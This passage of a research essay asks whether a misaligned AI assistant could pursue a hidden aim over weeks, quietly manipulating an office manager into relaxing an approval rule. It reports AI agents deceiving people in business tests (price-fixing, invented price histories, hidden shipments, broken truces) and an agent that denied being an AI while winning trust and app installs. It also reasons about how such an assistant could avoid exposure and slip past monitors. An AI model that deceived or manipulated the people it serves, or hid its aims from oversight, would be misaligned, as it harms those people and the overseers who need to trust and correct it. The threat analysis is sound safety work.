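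The 18 per cent gain probably overstates what a profile of a real person would add. The simulated client follows the instructions in its profile, so a persuader who reads that profile knows much of what determines the client's reactions. No assistant has a comparable document about the manager.

### Simulated customers over ten years

*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying sustained influence. Its PERSIST dataset contains 643 conversations in which 60 invented customers renew their car insurance between 2015 and 2025. Language models wrote most of the dialogue, and people wrote some of the customers' lines. Between renewals, a customer may have an accident, lose a job or have a bad experience with a claim, and these events change how much the customer trusts the insurer or cares about price.

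MERIT is a memory system for the model that sells the insurance. It stores four kinds of information about each customer:

- summaries of past conversations;
- estimates of the customer's trust, sensitivity to price and readiness to decide;
- a record of which persuasive strategies have worked;
- the history of discounts requested and offered.

The system also keeps examples of effective replies, with explanations of why they suited that customer. The model reads the relevant records before it answers and needs no retraining. A similar system in the office could record that the manager ignored an argument about speed but agreed to a proposal that came with a written procedure.

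Another model rated the persuasive appeal of the replies from 1 to 5. With MERIT, the rating rose from 3.25 without memory to 4.10 for the small model Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 3.52 to 4.74 for the larger GLM-5.1. But a simpler system that kept running summaries reached 4.68 with GLM-5.1, so MERIT's specialised records added only 0.06 points. Removing any one part of MERIT from the small model lowered the rating to between 2.2 and 2.6, well below its rating without memory. This makes it hard to tell which kind of memory helps, because a system with most of its parts should not do worse than one with none.

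These ratings measure how persuasive a reply looks, not whether it changes a decision. The simulated customers accepted between 70.4 and 83.3 per cent of renewals each year, but Kirti and colleagues give no acceptance rates for the systems they compare with MERIT. The experiment shows that a model can use a long history to write more appealing messages to simulated customers, but it did not test whether the history would make real customers more likely to agree.

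### What months of private disclosure might add

Age, education and party are a poor substitute for what someone tells an assistant over months. In the Levers experiments, the model also had to argue for a fixed position, so tailoring could affect only how it argued. The office assistant could use what it knew to change what it asked for and when.

Knowing more about the user might still add less than this suggests. A few facts may provide most of the benefit, and the inferred profiles in Ψ-Bench offer some evidence for this. The manager might have revealed those facts in a single conversation if the assistant had asked why she objected. A long history also contains outdated information and mistaken guesses, which could lead the assistant to make the wrong offer with more confidence.

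We therefore can't tell from the small effects of tailoring found so far how much more persuasive a model would be if it knew a user well. To measure this, researchers would need people who had used an assistant for months and agreed to let a model draw on their real history. They could then compare how well the same model persuades people with and without that history, leaving it free to adapt its requests.

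## Can a model pursue one hidden aim across many contacts?

An assistant that understood the manager perfectly would still fail if it had stopped working on the approval rule by week four. Keeping to one aim is a separate ability from understanding a person, and models have improved at it quickly. But most of the evidence comes from software tasks and simulated businesses, where the model had an openly stated goal and no need to hide it from the people who set it.

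Over six weeks, the assistant spends nearly all its time on ordinary work, but it must still be aiming for the exemption at the end. It has to keep track of what it has told each person. If it tells the manager that the daily list will save her time and tells the head of security that the list will make checking stricter, the two may compare what they heard. What it tells the manager in week six must also be consistent with what it told her in week three. It has to avoid the subject while the auditors are in the building and return to it afterwards without a reminder. Once the manager has refused, it has to work out whether the problem was the proposal, the timing or the reasons it gave.

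The assistant in the example relies mostly on true statements, so it has few false claims to keep consistent. If it had invented a security incident in week two, it would have to keep the details consistent for a month.

### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expresses the ability to do long tasks as a **time horizon**. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures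 how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range is 5 to 66 hours. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

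The ranges are so wide because the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remain that could show their limits. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Newer models probably have longer horizons. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available, which was extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rather than measured on tasks.

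### Five hours of work over six weeks

Suppose the assistant needs thirty ten-minute contacts over six weeks to win the exemption. That is five hours of work, well within the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The model does not run between sessions, so a gap of three weeks is no harder for it than a gap of three minutes, provided it still has its notes. But circumstances can change over those six weeks. The manager may go on leave, the company may rewrite its procedures, or the developer may replace the model with a newer version.

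It is less clear that the campaign counts as a five-hour task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. Thirty unrelated favours would be like the maths problems, but the thirty-day trial is like the debugging because it was a response to the manager's earlier refusal.

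METR's tasks also differ from the campaign in ways that should make the campaign harder. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work. Software can score every task automatically, none of them involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. The manager has aims of her own, her patience is limited, and one mistake could end the campaign. No software scores the assistant's remarks, so it may not find out for weeks whether one made her more willing or more wary.

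Figures from real workplaces support this caution. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete tasks for their own researchers. Naam estimates from these data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Naam was arguing that well-known forecasts are too fast, and AI research is probably harder than running a manager's daily list, so we can't apply the nine-minute figure to the campaign. Still, with a gap this large, a 12-hour horizon on tidy tasks can't establish that a model could manage five hours of untidy ones.

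### Thirty contacts at 97 per cent

A long campaign gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If it handles each contact without a mistake 97 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, the probability that it handles thirty contacts without a mistake is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. That probability is 74 per cent if the success rate per contact is 99 per cent, and 4 per cent if it is 90 per cent.

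Nobody has measured this reliability for manipulation, but METR's results allow a crude guess. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a model with a 12-hour horizon would get through ten minutes 99 per cent of the time and five hours 75 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about the horizon alone means the five-hour figure could range from 50 to 95 per cent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is no guide to reliable performance and that there are no data at 95 or 99 per cent. METR accepts that it cannot yet measure a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects a similar trend at that level.

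However, the campaign doesn't have to be flawless. An assistant that forgets a detail or picks a bad moment can apologise and try again, which would add about one contact to the thirty on average. Exposure is much harder to recover from, because if the manager realises what the requests are for, she will probably tell others, and the company may then search the assistant's conversations with everyone else.

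If the assistant slips in 3% of contacts and a share *f* of those slips expose its aim, the probability that the aim stays hidden through *n* contacts is (1 − 0.03*f*)ⁿ. The last column of the table is for an assistant that runs ten such campaigns, all of which end if one is exposed.

| Share of slips that expose the aim | Stays hidden with one manager, 30 contacts (%) | Stays hidden with ten managers, 300 contacts (%) |
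|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 0.01 |
| Half | 64 | 1 |
| One in ten | 91 | 41 |
| One in a hundred | 99 | 91 |

Compounding is therefore a weak defence for a single manager if most slips are harmless, but a much better one for a whole company. Its strength also depends on somebody recognising a slip. Failing software often produces an error message, but a suspicious manager may say nothing and start reading the daily list again, so the assistant might carry on without knowing it had anything to repair. Even a slip she overlooks in week two stays in the chat log, where an investigator could find it months later.

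The assumption of independence is doubtful too. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the assistant handled 97 per cent of managers perfectly and always blundered with the others, 97 per cent of its campaigns would be flawless. If it instead handled twenty-nine routine contacts perfectly but always mishandled the refusal, its average per contact would still be about 97 per cent, but no campaign would be flawless. Testers would learn more from the few contacts a campaign depends on than from an average over all of them.

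### Does the aim survive?

An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, shows **goal drift** when it departs from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as maximising profit. The models then received news articles and emails from colleagues and investors that promoted a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never ordered them to adopt it.

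The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no goal drift) to 1 (complete drift) when their instructions simply stated the profit goal. Drift fell significantly when the instructions emphasized that profit was the only goal. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), but every model drifted to some extent.

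Newer models are better at keeping to a goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 simulated quarters of pressure, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal. The others held to it apart from minor fluctuations.

Another of their experiments resembles the assistant's retreat before the audit. The instructions told each model to minimise emissions until the fund passed a threshold and then return to maximising profit. The models got no reminder to switch. The newer models consistently recognised when to do so, and most then drifted little. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified which goal now applied but often failed to pursue it effectively. An assistant could similarly retain its aim of getting the exemption after the audit but fail to propose it.

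Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, even though they had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in a model's instructions with its opposite after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

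An assistant that reads its past conversations is in a similar position. The record of the six weeks is almost entirely honest help, with a handful of requests about approvals. If models tend to continue the behaviour in their history, that record could lead the assistant to return to honest help and end the campaign. The same tendency could also prolong the campaign. If the developer replaced the misaligned model in week five, an aligned successor might keep leaving failed changes off the daily list because the record makes that look like the normal way to write it. The experiments did not test either case, and their handovers involved open trading decisions, not deception.

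Menon and colleagues point out that goal drift currently limits the risk from deceptive or manipulative agents, so models that hold their goals better would remove some of this protection. Developers want agents to stay on task for ordinary work, but they cannot easily improve this without also making agents better at sticking to harmful goals.

The instructions in these experiments reminded the model of its goal at every step, but a hidden aim would come without such reminders. If a misaligned aim came from training, it would be in the model's weights in every session, but the model might not act on it in a conversation about budgets. The trading simulations also ran without breaks, whereas the assistant has to resume its campaign in thirty separate chats.

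### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, gives models a much longer assignment. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock and prices, negotiates with suppliers who may be hostile, and works through many millions of tokens.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench with just over $8,000 on average. By September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). An agent that lost track of its orders or stopped pursuing profit halfway through the year would be unlikely to finish with that much, so current models can evidently pursue a stated aim through a very long series of small decisions.

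Some agents also kept up deceptions. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that, in a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 4.6 steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and had written this down as a policy, which is a simple way to behave consistently over many contacts.

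The models were told only to make as much money as possible, so they seem to have come up with the deception themselves. They also had no attentive employer to hide it from. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a channel for reporting problems to management that sent the same automatic reply to every message and never led to action. Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could be illegal, but later moved towards similar arrangements. In one run, it reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty.

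In the simulation, an agent could recover from being exposed. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival agents across its runs and could keep trading after each one. A person who had been betrayed once would be less likely to agree again, and the office campaign needed the manager's agreement several times. GPT-5.6 Sol broke only two truces and paid customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5, and it still won. The results therefore show persistence, but Opus 5's behaviour in particular is poor evidence of the restraint that a long campaign with one person would require.

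### A real shop with persistent customers

Human customers have given agents more trouble. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling metal cubes at a loss, and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

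In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, Claudius gained customer records, a tool for setting itself reminders, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the fixed procedure among the most effective changes and compares it to institutional memory. Much of an agent's consistency can therefore come from the tools around it. A company that gives its office assistant customer records and reminders for honest reasons also makes a long manipulation campaign easier.

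Claudius remained easy to persuade. During a vote to name its new manager, which was another AI agent, an employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive. Anthropic suspects that such failures happen because training models to be helpful makes them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. An assistant with this weakness might give up on the exemption as soon as the manager said the subject upset her.

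This gives some reason to doubt that a model could keep pursuing a hidden aim when a person pushes back, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Many of Claudius's customers enjoyed trying to make it fail, while the manager doesn't know there is anything to resist. Claudius also ran on models about a year older than those that earned the most in the September simulations. A shop run by a newer model, with customers who don't know they are in a test, would be better evidence than either Claudius's shop or the simulations.

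### Copies that work together

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, so the manager, her deputy and the head of security might each talk to a different copy. If the copies worked together, one could find out what worries the deputy while another prepared the manager for a request.

Project Vend suggests that copies of a model may agree with one another easily and still be bad at catching one another's mistakes. Claudius's manager used the same underlying model and was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they shared many of the same blind spots. To avoid exposure, a hidden campaign would need its copies to catch one another's mistakes.

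Separate agents can still coordinate when doing so is profitable. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, and bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. But Claude Opus 5 broke its truces, and Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude.

The agents in these simulations ran competing businesses, and each had an obvious reason to want higher prices. The results therefore do not show that copies would develop a common aim of their own and steer a group of people towards it for weeks, which would also require them to tell every person a compatible story. Each extra copy adds contacts that could go wrong, and each extra person gives the manager someone else to compare notes with. If the copies send one another messages, they leave a record for investigators, but without messages they can easily contradict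 one another.

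## What stages do recruiters, groomers and scammers go through, and which could a model carry out?

An assistant that can keep one aim for six weeks also needs to know what to do in the first week. People who set out to influence someone over a long period usually work in stages, and each stage requires different skills. Practitioners or researchers have described intelligence officers, people who sexually abuse children and organised scammers as working this way, though the three groups have little else in common. These accounts let us consider a model's abilities one stage at a time.

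### How intelligence officers recruit spies

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) describes the six steps that CIA officers follow. The officer spots someone who might have useful information, then assesses the person's access, motives and weaknesses. Next, the officer builds a relationship and finds out how the person responds to small requests. The officer asks the person to spy only after this. After that, the officer trains the spy, holds meetings and gives new assignments. Finally, the officer passes the spy to a colleague or ends contact.

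Intelligence officers traditionally use the mnemonic MICE to explain why people agree to spy. It stands for money, ideology, compromise (meaning blackmail) and ego. Burkett considers this list too shallow because it reduces each person to one weakness. It also encourages officers to control people through that weakness, for instance by withholding pay, which can make the information those people provide unreliable. Blackmail also works badly, because people who spy under threat resent it and do as little as they can. Burkett would replace MICE with RASCLS, which stands for six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof (taking one's cue from what others do).

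One of his main examples is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 planning to sell information once, for $50,000. The KGB officer who dealt with him made no threats and talked about how to keep him safe. Ames then wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, and he went on spying until his arrest in 1994. Money explains why he approached the Soviets, but not why he gave away so much more than he had planned to sell. However, the story comes from the memoir of the KGB officer, who had reason to present the outcome as his achievement.

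An officer could also use MICE and RASCLS together, since MICE lists what a person may want and RASCLS lists ways a recruiter can influence them. In the office example, the manager's fear of blame is a motive, and the two weeks of useful work before the first request are a form of reciprocation. A model would have to infer the motive and then adapt its behavior to it.

Intelligence specialists are considering whether AI could do some of this work. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from the US think tank SCSP, has a chapter on AI and the recruitment cycle.

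### What prevention research says about grooming

In grooming, an abuser manipulates a child to make abuse easier and the child less likely to tell anyone. Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, tested a model with five stages: selecting a child, gaining access and isolating the child, developing trust, desensitising the child to sexual content and contact, and maintaining the situation after the abuse. They asked 18 experts to rate the relevance of each stage and of 77 behaviours from earlier literature. The ratings supported all five stages and 42 of the behaviours.

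"Validation" here means that experts agreed on what belongs in the model. It does not show that abusers go through the stages in order or that the model can predict abuse, and it covers only in-person grooming. For online grooming, *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* describes similar stages that do not always occur in a fixed order.

This research adds two tactics to the recruitment cycle. Abusers isolate the target from people who might object, and they often try to win over those people too. Winters and colleagues describe how some gain the trust of the child's family or of a whole community, which gives them more access and makes disclosure less likely. The office assistant would do the equivalent by making itself useful to the head of security and the manager's deputy, so that neither is inclined to question the daily list.

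Grooming also often looks like ordinary kindness. In *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), Winters and Jeglic gave each participant one of six stories describing different stages. Their estimates of whether the person in the story was an abuser did not differ between the stories, so people may be unable to recognise grooming before they know the outcome. A reviewer reading the office assistant's messages would have the same difficulty.

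### How romance-baiting scams divide the work

Of the three, romance-baiting scams are the closest to what a language model could do, because they happen mostly in text. A scammer builds a friendship or romance with a stranger, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in South-East Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

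The researchers divide the scam into three stages:

- **Hook:** Workers contact large numbers of strangers and soon drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
- **Line:** Workers build trust with the remaining people over weeks or months.
- **Sinker:** Senior staff take over and get the victim to invest, often in increasing amounts.

According to the paper's abstract, 87 per cent of scam labour consists of systematised conversation that AI could readily take over. This figure is the share of staff who worked on the Hook and Line stages in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Other operations may differ, and software may not be able to do everything these workers did.

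Still, the workers followed detailed playbooks, and standard training let people with no experience start quickly. This suggests that gaining a stranger's trust doesn't require rare talent. Burkett similarly complains that the CIA calls its best officers "natural recruiters" and so misses chances to teach their skills to others.

Scam groups already use language models. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider mentioned daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies. Gressel and colleagues heard of no fully automated Line and no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. The lack of full automation is therefore weak evidence that models lack the skills.

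### Do small commitments prepare larger ones?

In all three accounts, smaller steps come before larger ones. Burkett says small commitments during development can grow into full recruitment because people want to be consistent. Psychologists call making a small request to prepare someone for a larger one the **foot-in-the-door** technique.

The classic evidence comes from two California experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966). In the first, the researchers telephoned women at home and asked some of them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing every product in it. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who received only the large request. Another group had agreed to answer the questions but was never asked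 them, and 33 per cent of that group accepted the visit. Doing the favour may therefore matter more than agreeing to it, although groups of 36 are too small to be sure.

In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign about careful driving on the front lawn. Only 17 per cent of people agreed when this was the first request. When someone else had asked them about two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76 per cent agreed. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request concerned a different issue and a different kind of favour.

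Later results are much weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, tend to find small effects, and that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. The same project repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, the technique worked only in Ukraine, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

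The usual explanation, that people conclude from a small favour that they are helpful, also has problems. It implies that a first favour that takes more effort should have a larger effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), an early meta-analysis, did not find this pattern and judged the theory seriously flawed.

Timing and who makes the request may explain some of the variation. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), the larger request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or a different one. The small request increased agreement in every case except when the same person asked again immediately. An assistant that waits several days between requests would avoid that exception. But the experiment may overstate the benefit, because only people who had granted the small request received the larger one, and they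 may have been more agreeable than the control group from the start.

Burkett presents RASCLS as the product of decades of experiments, but those experiments only modestly support the commitment principle. Small steps can also prepare larger ones without changing how people see themselves. The daily list makes the manager less likely to read each change, whether or not she cares about being consistent. A small request also reveals who is willing, even if it makes no one more cooperative. If the manager had rejected the list, the assistant would have learned at little risk that a request for the exemption was unlikely to succeed.

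### Which stages could a model carry out?

The table combines the three accounts and adds the best evidence from the experiments described so far. Its last column lists what those experiments did not cover, though other researchers may have studied some of it.

| Stage | Skill required | Best evidence that models have the skill | What those experiments did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a person | Working out who has the necessary access and might be receptive | *Beyond PII* reports that models can infer age, income and location from text | Finding the right person in an organisation |
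| Assessing them | Learning what they want and fear | Moore and colleagues found that o3 persuaded more people when it could see their values, but seldom asked about them | Newer models that can correct their guesses over weeks |
| Developing trust | Regular, attentive contact | Kirk and colleagues measured attachment over four weeks; in a seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a model won more trust than human partners did | Trust that rests on good work, or that has to survive a refusal |
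| Getting small commitments | Choosing requests that prepare later ones | Only indirect: Menon and colleagues found that models could put off a goal and return to it without a reminder | Planning a series of requests to a real person |
| Making the main request | Choosing the moment and responding to resistance | Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that AI increased petition signing | Requests that carry a serious risk or breach a duty |
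| Keeping the person's cooperation | Maintaining the relationship and hiding the aim | Andon Labs found that agents kept up deceptions in simulated businesses | Real people who become suspicious and talk to one another |

The evidence that a model could carry out these stages is strongest for building trust and making a small request, and weakest for assessing someone and deciding which small request should come next. Scam workers get help with those last two from playbooks and managers. A misaligned model would have to do both itself, although it may have learned something about them from published accounts of recruitment and fraud.

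Some campaigns can skip stages. The office assistant doesn't have to find anyone, because the company has already assigned it to the manager who approves its changes. Much of the development also happens during normal work.

### Why scam groups keep the last stage for senior staff

All 145 insiders said that ordinary workers gain a victim's trust and then hand the victim over to a specialist. If they do this because the final stage, the Sinker, is much harder, a model that can do the Hook and Line might still fail at it. Insiders do describe the Sinker as difficult, because the specialist has to improvise, notice changes in the victim's mood and respond to resistance immediately. Models have struggled with similar demands, as when Anthropic's shopkeeping agent gave in to its customers.

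But caution about money could produce the same arrangement even if the Sinker were only slightly harder. A failed final request wastes weeks of work, compared with a few seconds for a failed first message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists succeed with 60 per cent of the victims they take over, ordinary workers would succeed with 50 per cent, and each success brings in $50,000. Each handover would then bring in an extra $5,000 on average.

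The groups probably also have reasons for the handover that are unrelated to conversational skill. Many of their workers are there under duress and might warn a victim or divert the payment. The final stage also involves running the fake investment platform and laundering the money. The groups keep human workers away from this stage too, so the handover is not evidence of a weakness specific to language models.

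No figures are available on how often specialists and ordinary workers succeed with similar victims, so we can't tell whether the handover reflects difficulty or caution. A developer therefore can't use it as evidence that a model would fail at the last stage. The manager's final decision also differs from a scam victim's, because she answers to auditors, while a victim can often send money without consulting anyone.

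### Do the stages only describe successful cases?

Stage models may make influence look more orderly than it is. Burkett's examples are famous spies, most of whom were eventually exposed. People who ignored a recruiter's first approach rarely appear in such histories, so nobody can tell how often the same steps failed. Grooming research has a similar problem because it relies largely on cases that have come to light. *The Sexual Grooming Scale–Victim Version* (2021), by Winters and Jeglic, turns the five-stage model into a questionnaire and tries it out with 115 adults who were abused as children. This adds evidence from victims to that from experts, but the victims answered knowing how events had ended.

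For *I Knew It All Along* (2016), Winters and Jeglic had 526 students read one of six stories about an adult and a child. Once students knew about the abuse, they greatly overestimated how likely they would have been to predict it. They could also recognise some grooming behaviour, which conflicts with the researchers' other study from that year. People may therefore be able to recognise grooming early, but not nearly as easily as it seems afterwards.

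This objection applies less to the scam research. The interviewees described their daily work, including the many people they dropped, and the stages correspond to a real division of labour between junior and senior staff. But an organisation's use of stages doesn't prove that every stage is necessary. Workers filter people so strictly in the Hook because the Line takes up so much of their time. A model's time may eventually cost much less, in which case a scammer could build trust with many of the people whom human workers now reject.

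### Could a model just look for people who are already willing?

Serious harm doesn't always require long manipulation, and a system that talks to millions of people might skip development. Ames made contact without being persuaded. Some sexual offenders don't build a relationship either. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* distinguishes online grooming from solicitation, which can consist of a single brief contact. Winters and colleagues cite estimates that only 30 to 45 per cent of child sexual abusers groom their victims, although the underlying studies date from 1978 and 1998.

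Whether this approach would work for a misaligned model depends on how many people could give it what it needs. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree immediately to an improper request. A model that asked a million people would find about a hundred willing ones, which is enough for a task anyone could do, such as posting a message or renting a computer. But if only five people in a company can relax the approval rule, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 0.05 per cent. The model would then have to persuade one of the five, which is why recruiters consider a person's access as well as their attitude.

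Asking so many people is also risky. If one in a thousand of those million people reported the request, the developer would receive a thousand reports, ten for every person who agreed. Human recruiters develop a relationship partly to avoid being reported, since it lets them find out how someone might react before they ask for anything serious.

A volunteer may also need careful handling afterwards. Ames planned to sell secrets only once, and it took the KGB officer's attention to turn that into nine years of spying. Such handling matters for a lasting change, such as the relaxed approval rule, but not for a permission that takes effect immediately.

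An assistant could reduce the risk of exposure by finding out who already agrees with it before asking for anything. If hundreds of people at a company use it, some will complain about the approval rule unprompted, and one of them may have the authority to change it. The assistant could then make a single request to that person. A monitor that looked for gradual escalation would find none, because the assistant would have spent the earlier weeks doing its job and remembering who had complained.

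## What happened when a model built trust for a week and then made a request?

None of the scam workers who spoke to Gressel and colleagues described an AI that built a victim's trust entirely on its own, so the researchers tested whether one could. In their experiment, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, an AI agent and a human each texted people for a week and then asked them to install an app. People trusted the agent more than the human and did what it asked more often, but only 22 people completed the experiment, and the researchers did most of the agent's planning.

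### Seven days on WhatsApp

The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people. The rules allowed only text, and the conversations stayed platonic.

The human partners were staff at the first author's university who had received six hours of training and some feedback from a small pilot. They and the agent followed similar seven-day agendas, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and on chats with real victims. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated how much they trusted each partner, and only afterwards learned that one was an AI.

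Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation. Every morning, software assembled a prompt from the agent's invented life story, that day's agenda, the summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. Other software timed the replies to resemble a person's and kept the agent offline at night. After a long silence, the agent wrote first if a model judged that the participant seemed open to more conversation.

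The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, but participants readily accepted its excuse that it was forgetful. When they asked whether it was an AI, it denied it, as instructed. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that only one of the 22 participants realized without help that it was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

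Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. Another possible explanation is that choosing between two partners is easier than becoming suspicious of one without being prompted. In that case, participants had useful evidence all along but no reason to examine it, and a midweek warning might have helped.

### More trust, but mostly of one kind

Greenberg reports that participants gave the agent an average trust score of 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the human partners 3.31. The score combines several questionnaires. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if people trusted the agent and the human partners equally.

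| What participants rated | Difference in the agent's favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Significant | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | Significant | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Not significant | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | Not significant | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Significant | 0.007 |

Making five comparisons raises the probability that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. If we divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by five to allow for this, the results for emotional and overall trust are still statistically significant, but the result for connection isn't.

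The emotional trust questions asked whether participants could confide in their partner and whether they would worry about the partner using their hurt feelings against them. The reliableness questions asked whether the partner would keep a promise or turn up to a meeting. The manager's trust in the office example is closer to reliableness. The evidence that the agent had an advantage is weaker for that kind of trust, though 22 people are too few to rule one out.

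Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the agent, or 2.3 to 4 times as many as they sent to the human partner, although Gressel and colleagues call the difference nearly double. One participant called the agent's company "almost addictive", and another praised the agent as a very good listener. Greater contact could explain some of the difference in trust, because people may come to trust whoever they talk to most. This wouldn't make the result less worrying, since a model can give many people this much attention at once.

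### How much can 22 people show?

On the seventh day, 46 per cent of participants complied with the agent's request and 18 per cent with the human partners'. Gressel and colleagues give only percentages, but with 22 participants these must be about 10 and 4 people. The separate 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 27 to 65 per cent for the agent and 7 to 39 per cent for the human partners.

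These intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the difference is real, because the same people received both requests. Someone who installed both apps, or neither, tells us nothing about which partner was more persuasive. The appropriate test (McNemar's test) considers only the people who installed one app and asks how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Its result depends on how many people installed both, which the researchers do not report. These are the possibilities:

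| Installed both apps | Only the agent's | Only the human's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

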